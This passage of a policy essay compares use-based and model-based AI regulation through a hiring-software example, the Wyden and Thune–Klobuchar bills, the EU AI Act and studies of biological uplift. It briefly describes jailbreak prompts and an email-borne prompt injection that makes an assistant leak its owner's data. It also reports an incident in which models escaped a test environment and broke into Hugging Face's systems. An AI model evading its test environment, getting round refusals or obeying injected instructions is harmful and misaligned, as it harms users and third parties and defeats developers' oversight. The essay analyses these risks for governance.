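The statement created no new rights or duties. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Four Federal Agencies Reaffirm Authority to Monitor Automated Systems for Unlawful Discrimination* (2023), thought it contained nothing new and took it as a tacit admission that comprehensive AI legislation was unlikely soon. That forecast proved correct. By April 2024 nine federal bodies had signed a similar statement, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

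For the retail chain, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids deliberate discrimination by race, sex, religion or national origin. It also forbids disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice screens out one group disproportionately and the employer cannot show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths between two groups' selection rates as evidence of disparate impact. If the software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the rates are 30 percent and 21 percent, and the ratio is 0.7. The chain would have to justify the ranking even though the vendor designed it. The vendor's position is less settled, though in 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant sue the software company Workday on the theory that it acted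 as the employers' agent. The developer of the underlying model has almost no duty under Title VII, because it neither employs the applicants nor selects them.

One early EEOC case involved iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them discovered the rule by applying again with a later date of birth, which got her an interview. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants, adopt new policies, train its staff and invite the applicants to apply again. The case shows that existing law can deal with discrimination by software, but it was an easy case because someone had written the age limits into the program. An investigator would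 find no such rule in a model that scores older applicants slightly lower.

Regulators can occasionally use existing law against a model itself. The joint statement said the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected. In 2021, for example, the photo app company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition, and agreed to delete the models it had trained on their pictures. The FTC could order this because the company had deceived consumers.

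### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

On 21 September, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and 11 other Democratic senators introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, which would have added a duty to test systems used to make "critical decisions". These are decisions that significantly affect a person's access to, or the cost of, such things as work, education, housing, health care, credit, utilities or legal services. The bill would have let the FTC add comparable categories by rule, which partly answers the objection that a list of uses soon goes out of date.

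The bill covered two groups of companies. The first was larger companies that used software in critical decisions. They had to have more than $50 million in average annual receipts, be worth more than $250 million, or handle identifying information on more than a million people, households or devices for such systems. The retail chain qualifies by its receipts. The second group was companies that supplied the software. Their thresholds were lower, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in value, so the vendor qualifies too. Without the lower thresholds, a large employer could have bought its software from a firm too small to be covered.

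It is harder to decide whether the model's developer qualifies. The bill covered a supplier that "reasonably expects" a large company to use its system in critical decisions. A developer that advertises its model to makers of hiring software clearly expects this, but one that sells general access to millions of customers could argue that it expects no particular use. The FTC or a court would have had to settle the question.

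Each covered company would carry out an impact assessment before and after deployment. For the hiring software, the work would run roughly in this order:

1. Describe how the chain chose applicants before, including the known faults of that process, and say what the software should improve.
2. Consult people inside and outside the company, such as employees and representatives of affected groups, and record which advice it rejected and why.
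3. Record where the data came from and whether it represents the people who will apply.
4. Measure performance in tests and in real use, and compare results by race, sex, age, disability and other characteristics where the company has the information.
5. Check whether applicants receive notice, can opt out, and can contest or appeal a decision.
6. Identify likely serious harms, try to remove or reduce them, and give reasons for any left in place.

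The first step is sensible, and critics of AI often skip it. Managers who read applications by hand have biases too, and a company cannot tell whether software has made hiring fairer without knowing how fair it was before.

The FTC would receive a summary report, not the full assessment, before a new system went into use and every year after that. The summary would include the test results and any differences between groups. The public would get less detail, through a searchable database listing the company, the type of decision, the sources of data where possible, the kinds of measurement used and any way to appeal. An applicant could learn from it that the chain used ranking software, but not that the software advanced 21 percent of women and 30 percent of men.

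The bill did not require companies to get the FTC's approval before using the software. Senator Ron Wyden's office, in *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023 Summary*, presented this as an advantage over proposals for new agencies and "burdensome licensing regimes". The bill's weak point was the phrase "to the extent possible", which qualified the whole assessment. A company could record that it had skipped a step because another firm had not supplied the information. The timetable was also slow, giving the FTC two years to write the rules and delaying their effect for another two. Even if Congress had enacted the bill the day it was introduced, companies might have had no duties until September 2027. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

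### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* on 15 November with two more senators from each party. The bill gave the Commerce Department the main role and sorted systems into two tiers by use.

"High-impact" systems were those that made decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. Deployers would send the department a transparency report before using such a system and every year after, covering its purpose, its data, the tests done and the plans for monitoring it. "Critical-impact" systems were those that collected biometric data such as face scans without consent, ran vital infrastructure or were used in criminal justice. Their deployers would have to complete a risk assessment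 at least 30 days before release and repeat it every two years. They would have 90 days after each assessment to report on it, so the department might receive the report two months after the system went into use. The department could not block a release because of the report's contents.

For the critical tier, the department would also write testing standards, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from industry, universities and non-profit groups. Companies would then certify their own compliance. A company could not legally certify a system if reasonable care would have shown the certificate to be false. American carmakers also certify their own compliance, and the arrangement is credible because federal standards specify tests that a car must pass and officials buy cars and crash them to check. The bill required standards in objective terms, but in 2023 there was no agreed test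 for whether an AI system was safe enough to help run a power station. Fines could reach the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and the department could bar a company that broke the law deliberately from deploying critical-impact systems.

The hiring software belongs in the high-impact tier, but the definition gave companies several ways to avoid that classification. The original text also required a system to pose a "significant risk", meaning one that was at once severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting. The Senate Commerce Committee loosened that definition in a revised version, which the U.S. Congress published on 18 December 2024. But the revision covered a hiring system only if it made the decision or substantially replaced human judgement. The chain could argue that its managers still chose whom to interview, even if they never looked beyond the top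 ten names. Wyden's bill covered any system whose output serves as a basis for a decision, so that argument would not exempt the software.

The revised text also applied only to high-impact systems that posed a significant risk to safety or violated rights under the Constitution or federal law. Under a literal reading, an employer's software would have to be breaking the law before anyone had to report on it. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, since the report was meant to uncover such problems.

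The revision did make it clearer who had which duties. A company that bought a system from a reporting deployer and did not substantially modify it counted as an "end user" and had no reporting duty. In the example, only the vendor would file a report, not the chain. The developer would have to give the vendor an overview of the training data, the model's known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses. However, the bill's fines applied only to deployers, so a developer that withheld this information from a hiring vendor risked no fine.

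The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* that the original bill was the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress but had significant shortcomings. The committee's revision came about two weeks before that Congress ended, and the full Senate never voted on it.

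### How a fault in the model could escape

The table sets out who would have answered for the hiring software under each set of rules.

| Rules | Retail chain | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Answers for discriminatory selection, whoever made the software | Possibly liable as the employer's agent | Little or no duty |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Assesses the software and reports to the FTC | Assesses what it sells and reports to the FTC | Same duties, if it reasonably expects such use |
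| Thune–Klobuchar bill, revised | None, if it uses the software unmodified | Reports to the Commerce Department | Informs the vendor, with no fine for failing to |

Suppose the vendor tests its software in March and finds that men and women advance at the same rate. In June the developer updates the model. The new version is better at most tasks, but it gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, and more women than men have taken time off to care for children. The developer never tested the model on job applications. The vendor's March results no longer apply to the product, and the chain does not know that the model has changed.

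If the software now advances 30 percent of men and 22 percent of women, a chain with 50 applicants of each sex in a month would see about 15 men and 11 women advance. Chance often produces a gap of that size. Across 200 similar customers, the vendor would see about 3,000 men and 2,200 women advance out of 10,000 of each, which chance could not explain. So the vendor is most likely to notice the fault, but only the developer can correct it in the model. After a year the chain would also have enough data to see the pattern, but by then it would have passed over about 48 women who should have advanced.

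The revised Thune–Klobuchar bill would not have required a new report in June, because the deployer had to update its report only if the system's purpose or type of data changed. Wyden's bill required continuing tests, which should eventually have revealed the problem to the vendor. The vendor could then have changed its instructions to the model or switched models. But unless the model's developer was a covered company, neither bill would have required it to fix the model or warn other customers, whose lending or tenant-screening software might have the same fault.

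Contracts could fill part of this gap. A vendor can insist that its model supplier give notice of updates or let it keep using an older version, and liability under Title VII gives employers a reason to demand the same from vendors. This would probably work for a bank that spends millions of dollars on AI, but a vendor with $8 million in receipts has much less influence over one of the largest companies in the world.

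### Labels and watermarks

Disclosure rules are less demanding for companies, since they require telling people that AI is involved but not judging its quality. Kennedy and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2023* that July. It required a clear notice on images, video, audio and text that AI had created or changed enough to alter their meaning. For images, video and audio, the file's metadata (information stored alongside the content) also had to include the tool used and the date and time. Developers had to prohibit customers from removing the notices and had to cut off those who did.

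A visible label is easy to crop out, and metadata is often lost in a screenshot. A watermark is harder to remove because it is a pattern in the content itself. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a method for watermarking text. Before choosing each word, the software uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then favours the green ones. Because the division keeps changing, readers don't notice the pattern. A detector built for the method can rebuild the lists and count the green words.

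If half the vocabulary is green each time, a 200-word passage written without the watermark should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that and would happen by chance less than once in 100 million passages, so it is very strong evidence that the watermark is present. Detection is less reliable for a 20-word passage, which has far fewer words to count, and for a long passage that has been rewritten, because rewriting replaces many of the green words.

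A missing watermark shows very little, because a person or another model may have written the text, or someone may have paraphrased a model's output. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the watermarking step. A watermark also doesn't show whether the content is true. It might reveal that an applicant used a particular model to write her cover letter, but not whether she has the qualifications it lists. Someone could also forge a watermark on a genuine recording to discredit it.

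Schatz and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, addressed some of these problems in the *AI Labeling Act of 2026*. Companies whose systems generate content would have to ensure that detection tools were available, and online platforms would have to display the labels and leave them intact. The bill would prohibit knowingly forging labels to deceive people and selling tools designed to remove them, with damages of up to $25,000 per violation and exceptions for good-faith research. It would also require chatbots to identify themselves. The Authors Guild and the National Association of Voice Actors, whose members compete with AI, supported the bill in *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, a release from Curtis's office. These measures should help honest companies label their output consistently, but they would do little about an anonymous scammer abroad who uses an open model.

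A content label also doesn't help the woman whom the hiring software ranked too low. She needs notice that software scored her, a reason for the score and someone to appeal to. IBM's transparency element covered the notice, and Wyden's bill would have made companies examine all three.

### Whether existing agencies could do the work

Coons had good grounds to object in May 2023 that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. The EEOC investigates complaints and can sue employers, but Title VII does not let it write binding rules, so it could not order companies to test hiring software. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds for consumers in court.

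Montgomery answered in an article for The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that Congress should invest in existing regulators because America had a mixed record of creating new ones. Wyden's bill, for example, would have given the FTC at least 50 people in a new technology bureau, allowed it to hire 25 more for consumer protection enforcement, and treated violations as breaches of an FTC rule, which carry fines. This approach is a good answer to Coons if Congress supplies the money and the powers, but Congress did not pass the bill, so Coons's objection still stands.

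In 2026 the FTC used its existing powers to investigate AI developers. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an investigation begun that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

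The FTC's investigation weakens the claim that existing agencies can reach only deployers, since the agency is demanding safety records from developers without any AI statute. A subpoena does not establish that a company broke the law, however. To win a case, the FTC would have to prove deception or unfairness. Unfairness requires substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Deception depends on what the company told the public, so the FTC has less to enforce against a developer that promises less about safety.

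Federal policy on discrimination has moved the other way. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. That April, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law, on the grounds that it pushes employers to consider race and sex to avoid being sued. The EEOC then decided that by the end of September it would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump also criticised Colorado's statute on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

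Deliberate exclusion, such as iTutorGroup's age limits, is still illegal, and the EEOC still handles it. The agency is unlikely to act when software advances 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women and no one intended the difference, although a product built on a general-purpose model is more likely to have this fault than deliberate exclusion. Title VII has not changed, so a rejected applicant can still sue. She would probably have to do so before she could see the selection rates, because no federal law requires the chain or its vendor to publish them.

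## Which risks call for rules on the model itself

The rejected applicant can sue the retail chain because it has an address, assets and records that a court can demand. Use-based rules generally depend on a deployer like this, which officials can find, inspect and fine. Some of the harms that senators discussed in 2023 have no such deployer. A terrorist who asks a chatbot about pathogens would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment, and a model that its developer is still testing has no deployer yet.

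Safety engineers make a similar distinction. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional assessment of a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. "Upstream" safety concerns a frontier model before anyone has settled on a use, including whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Use-based law applies downstream, so the case for regulating models depends on which harms that law would not cover.

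### The 2023 case for regulating frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published two months after the Senate hearing, made the most detailed early case for model-based rules. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies that such rules would cover, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They thought rules for particular sectors were valuable but would probably miss some of the most severe risks, for three reasons.

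A developer may not know what its model can do, and legislators who list dangerous uses in advance cannot include one that nobody knows is possible. A model's overall error falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to improve suddenly. Sceptics replied that some of these jumps came from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a jump where the model improved gradually. But a developer can also overlook a skill that grew slowly. Users discovered after release that models solved more problems when told to reason step by step. Access to a search engine or a calculator can also make a model more capable without changing the model itself.

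Another risk is that developers cannot reliably control what people do with a model after release. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, so that an AI assistant reading it sends the owner's private data to the attacker.

Capabilities also spread beyond the original developer. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on public websites. Even without a leak, other developers commonly matched a new result within one or two years. Thieves might also take a model before its release.

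Anderljung and colleagues concluded that government should set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to report on their work, and have a way to enforce these rules. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and did not think the models of 2023 yet posed risks that severe. They conceded that if millions of people could one day train a dangerous model, it might be better to regulate uses and strengthen society's defences than to supervise developers.

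### When a use-based rule fails

Four months earlier, *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) had examined when governments or companies should restrict an AI capability instead of waiting to punish its misuse. Anderljung and Hazell generally preferred responding after misuse, because the police can see what someone did with a tool, while its maker has to guess how people will use it. They favoured restrictions where later measures would not work well enough, the harm was large, and the restriction would spare most legitimate users.

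Together with the problems that Anderljung and colleagues described, this suggests four conditions under which a use-based rule fails:

1. The user is a criminal whom no rule on deployers reaches.
2. The harm can occur in training, testing or internal use, before any product exists.
3. The harm is too large to repair afterwards.
4. One fault in the model passes into thousands of products, and only the developer can fix it.

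A use-based rule fails when a risk combines a criminal user with irreparable harm, because officials have nobody to inspect before the attack and can do little for the victims after it. Neither condition alone is enough to justify regulating the model. When burglars use cars and telephones, the law mostly pursues the burglars. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but aviation officials can inspect the airline beforehand.

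The risk of serious harm before release is enough by itself to justify rules on the model, because a rule on deployers would not yet apply to anyone. Rules that begin when a product goes on sale would also come too late to prevent such harm. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. In the terms of the 2023 debate, this is still model-based regulation because the duties fall on developers.

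A shared fault justifies much lighter duties. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares dependence on a few models with dependence on a few makers of computer processors. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks exploited weaknesses in widely used processors, putting the security of a great many computers at risk at once. The hiring software had a similar but smaller problem when an update to the model lowered women's scores. The developer should have to warn its customers about significant changes, investigate their complaints and correct the fault, none of which requires a licence.

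Under these conditions, a use-based rule is inadequate, but a model-based rule must also prevent more harm than it causes. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They divide the total harm from misuse by the total value of legitimate use, then multiply the result by the ratio of the restriction's effect on misuse to its effect on legitimate use. The restriction is worthwhile if the product is above 1.

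Suppose people ask a model to write a million legitimate emails, each worth $1 to the sender, and 100 phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money and do $500 of harm each. The harm is $50,000 and the value is $1 million, so the first ratio is 0.05. A crude filter blocks 30 percent of the phishing requests and 10 percent of the legitimate ones, so the second ratio is 3. Multiplying the two gives 0.15, which means the filter prevents $15,000 of fraud but blocks $100,000 worth of useful email.

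If the same filter is applied to a million biology questions, also worth $1 each, and one question from somebody whose attack would do an expected $10 million of damage, the first ratio becomes 10 and the result becomes 30. The numbers are invented, but they show why a clumsy restriction can be sensible against rare, catastrophic misuse even when it would be foolish against common, minor misuse.

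### Eight harms from the 2023 debate

The table applies the conditions to eight harms that people raised in 2023. Loss of human control means a model pursues an objective in ways its developer cannot stop or correct.

| Harm | Criminal user out of reach | Possible before release | Too large to repair | Only the developer can fix it | Suitable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | No | No | No | Sometimes | Use-based, plus a duty on developers to correct shared faults |
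| Voice-clone fraud | Yes | No | Rarely | No | Use-based, plus defences at banks and phone companies |
| Election deepfakes | Often | No | Partly | No | Use-based, for campaigns and online platforms |
| Defamation by chatbot | No | No | Rarely | Often | Responsibility for whoever offers the chatbot, plus a duty to correct the model |
| Harm to children | Sometimes | No | Often, for the child | Sometimes | Use-based for chatbots, model-based for abuse imagery |
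| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Through theft or an insider | Yes | Partly | Model-based, if the model adds to the danger |
| Cyberattack | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Partly | Model-based for the most capable models, plus better defences |
| Loss of human control | No criminal needed | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Model-based, from training onwards |

Voice-clone fraud calls mostly for use-based rules, even though the fraudster may be impossible to find. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer, and if it doesn't, it can often refund the victim. A law could also require companies that sell voice-cloning software to check that the speaker has consented. That duty would fall on a developer, but it is use-based in substance because it applies to software made for one purpose.

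Election deepfakes are a harder case, because a country can't easily rerun an election after voters learn that a recording was false. The law can still reach campaigns, broadcasters and online platforms, which are responsible for much of what voters see. It can't reach an anonymous propagandist abroad, but a new duty on frontier developers would do little to stop him either, since he can use an image generator already in circulation.

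When a chatbot defames someone, the user is usually not at fault. A user asks about a local politician, for example, and the chatbot invents a criminal conviction. If the model's developer also runs the chatbot, it makes little difference whether the rules apply to the model or to its use. The choice matters when a smaller company has built the chatbot on a model it rents from the developer. That company can block answers about the politician, but only the developer can retrain the model to invent fewer convictions.

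"Harm to children" combines two problems that need different rules. A companion chatbot that encourages a 13-year-old to hurt herself is a company's product, so Congress could regulate its design and require age checks, much as it regulates toys. Sexual images of children are illegal however they are used. The people who make them are criminals, but the developer of an image model is well placed to remove such material from the training data and block requests for it. This justifies a narrow model-based duty, which would need to cover small image generators as well as frontier models.

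Cyberattacks range from defacing a website to disabling a hospital, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Most attacks do damage that money can put right, which favours ordinary security rules for the companies that hold the data or run the equipment. The case for relying on those rules is weaker when an attack could kill people, for example by cutting off a city's power in winter. Models can also do harm before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an unreleased research model did much of it. Rules on deployers would not have applied to that model because it had not been released.

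### The claim that safety is not a property of models

The main opposing argument came from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that, with a few exceptions, it is impossible to tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their example was phishing. An email asking a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline is an ordinary email. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so developers could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

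They argued that biological weapons present the same difficulty. Information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet. The hard part is obtaining the materials, growing the cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask along the way are about ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to guarantee that it never helped a terrorist.

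A model that told only the truth would still be useful to propagandists. Narayanan and Kapoor cited research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material. A propagandist could ask the model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that making a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things", so defences belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for instance, work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They made an exception for content that is harmful in any context, such as child abuse imagery, and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

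The argument is convincing for phishing, voice cloning and election propaganda, where harmful and innocent requests look alike and each misuse does limited harm. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because it depends on how much society would lose if models refused too often. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this point for sexual images in a later correction, where they noted that a model cannot tell whether the person shown consented but still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images. A developer could likewise refuse some advanced questions about dangerous viruses and give verified laboratories separate access. This would inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but far fewer people need that help than need help with email.

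Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the surrounding system or its use, so a blanket rule against either would be unhelpful. This is right, but it leaves open which measures belong where.

A stronger reply is that model-based regulation can require developers to test for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft, watch for suspicious accounts and report incidents, without requiring the model itself to be harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured some of these measures themselves. They wanted independent testers to warn early of what attackers could do with the latest models, and anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Monitoring is easier than refusal because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests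 from one account, while the model has to judge each request as it comes. Their argument is a good reason not to order developers to make misuse impossible, but it is not a reason to reject most of the other duties proposed in 2023.

It is also weak when applied to loss of human control. When a model escapes from a test, no malicious user is concealing the context. The test takes place in the developer's laboratory, and only the developer can watch the model, restrict its access to other computers or shut it down.

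### The comparison with computers and electricity

Opponents of model-based rules often compare AI with other general-purpose technologies. Congress has never required computer makers to prevent fraud, and Narayanan and Kapoor later put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expected AI to spread slowly, as those technologies did, giving institutions time to adapt. In a reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow where safety is critical but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but criminals can use it without institutional approval, and its developer can use it internally as soon as it works.

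A power company has to prevent surges, just as a wrench maker has to avoid bad steel, but nobody expects it to stop burglars from using electric drills. The comparison supports making AI developers responsible for faults that spread to all their customers, and counts against making them responsible for every crime committed with their models. Makers of general-purpose tools do sometimes block a serious misuse when they can do so cheaply. For example, Photoshop and many colour copiers are designed not to reproduce banknotes. None of these comparisons helps with a tool that could act against its owner's wishes, such as by breaking into another company's computers.

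### Marginal risk and defence at other points

A model that repeats what is already in a library adds no danger worth regulating. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out how to assess it for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and the same steps work for other models:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
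2. Establish how great the risk already is without the model.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could strengthen its defences in response.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They applied the framework to seven published studies of misuse, covering threats from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had not shown an increase in risk. Those six were incomplete but not necessarily wrong. The researchers themselves judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software weaknesses automatically and considerable for making sexual images of people without their consent. The framework thus gave more support to concern about a harm that already had many victims than to one of the main fears about frontier models.

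An assessment of marginal risk can go out of date because abilities and defences both change. Kapoor and colleagues based their 2024 finding on software weaknesses partly on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions can be measured. The framework also cannot deal with risks that nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues expressly left out scenarios in which AI takes over. The framework is therefore a good test for claims about biological weapons or phishing, but not a reason to dismiss the risk of losing control of a model.

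A small marginal risk can matter if the harm is large. Suppose that ten people a year try to start an epidemic and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the annual risk of an epidemic rises from about 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. If the epidemic would kill a million people, the model adds about 9,000 expected deaths a year. It adds none if they could have found everything it provides on the internet. Nobody knows the true figures, so the case for strict model-based rules against biological weapons depends heavily on the measurements made since 2023.

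Screening DNA orders would reduce how much a rule on models has to achieve. Many biological attacks would require the attacker to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If screening stopped nine in ten of these attempts, with or without AI, the model would add about 900 expected deaths a year instead of 9,000. Screening also works against terrorists who do not use AI, and Anderljung and colleagues recommended it alongside their proposal. But an attacker may find a supplier that does not screen, or alter a sequence to avoid detection, and 900 expected deaths a year would still justify a fairly expensive rule.

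Regulating the model can also be the wrong approach. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who reversed the toxicity setting in a drug-discovery program in 2021. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical warfare agents. A law on frontier models would not have covered software that small, so controls on chemical ingredients and checks by the companies that synthesise chemicals would do more against this threat.

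### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union tried to regulate AI mainly by use and ended up regulating models as well. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, explains that the European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risks. Montgomery had praised this approach to the senators. General-purpose models did not fit easily into it because they have no single level of risk.

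The Parliament wanted binding duties on the developers of such models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The negotiators settled the dispute that December with two levels of duties. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document them, give information to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models also have to test them, protect them from theft, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

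The basic duties correspond closely to the condition about shared faults, and the additional ones to the conditions about criminals and irreparable harm. The Act deals less well with harm before release. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model that the developer uses only internally. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

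The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if its developer gives them inadequate documentation. Neither of the main American bills offered the hiring software's vendor this remedy.

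Rules on high-risk uses, the centre of the original proposal, are further behind. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws cover. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presented the changes as simplification that kept the law's approach to risk. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considered the demands on high-risk systems excessive and thought the amendments had mostly provided more time. The delay weakens the claim that use-based rules are the simpler option. These rules need standards for many industries and regulators in 27 countries, and Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

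Supervising a few large developers took less preparation, but the Commission began with only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaign groups and researchers, including Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still relied on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations,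 including how much computing power a developer had used and what its tests had found.

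## What the evidence since 2023 shows about those risks

The case for model-based rules is strongest for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. In 2023 that case depended mostly on forecasts, because there had been few experiments and no serious incidents. Researchers have since run controlled trials, and in 2026 developers had to explain how their models broke into other companies' computers.

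### Biological weapons

Dario Amodei testified to senators on 25 July 2023, after Anthropic had spent six months studying the misuse of biology with outside experts, according to Fox News. He said that some steps in making a weapon still required specialist knowledge that was not on Google or in textbooks. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, by the Center for AI Policy, quotes him as warning of a substantial risk that within two to three years (by some time between July 2025 and July 2026) AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

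Early studies found that language models had little effect on people's ability to plan biological attacks. In January 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* by Mouton, Lucas and Guest. Small teams planned an attack on paper, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. The same month OpenAI published a study in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

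Both studies were small enough to miss a real effect, and both measured writing, not laboratory work. They are now mainly of historical interest because models soon became much better at the written part. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) put 322 questions about practical laboratory problems to models and expert virologists. The experts averaged about 22 percent on questions in their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people planned on paper how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

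The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body separate from the American one that became CAISI, saw the same trend. It had studied more than 30 models over two years when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Models far surpassed experts with doctorates in some aspects of biology and chemistry, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

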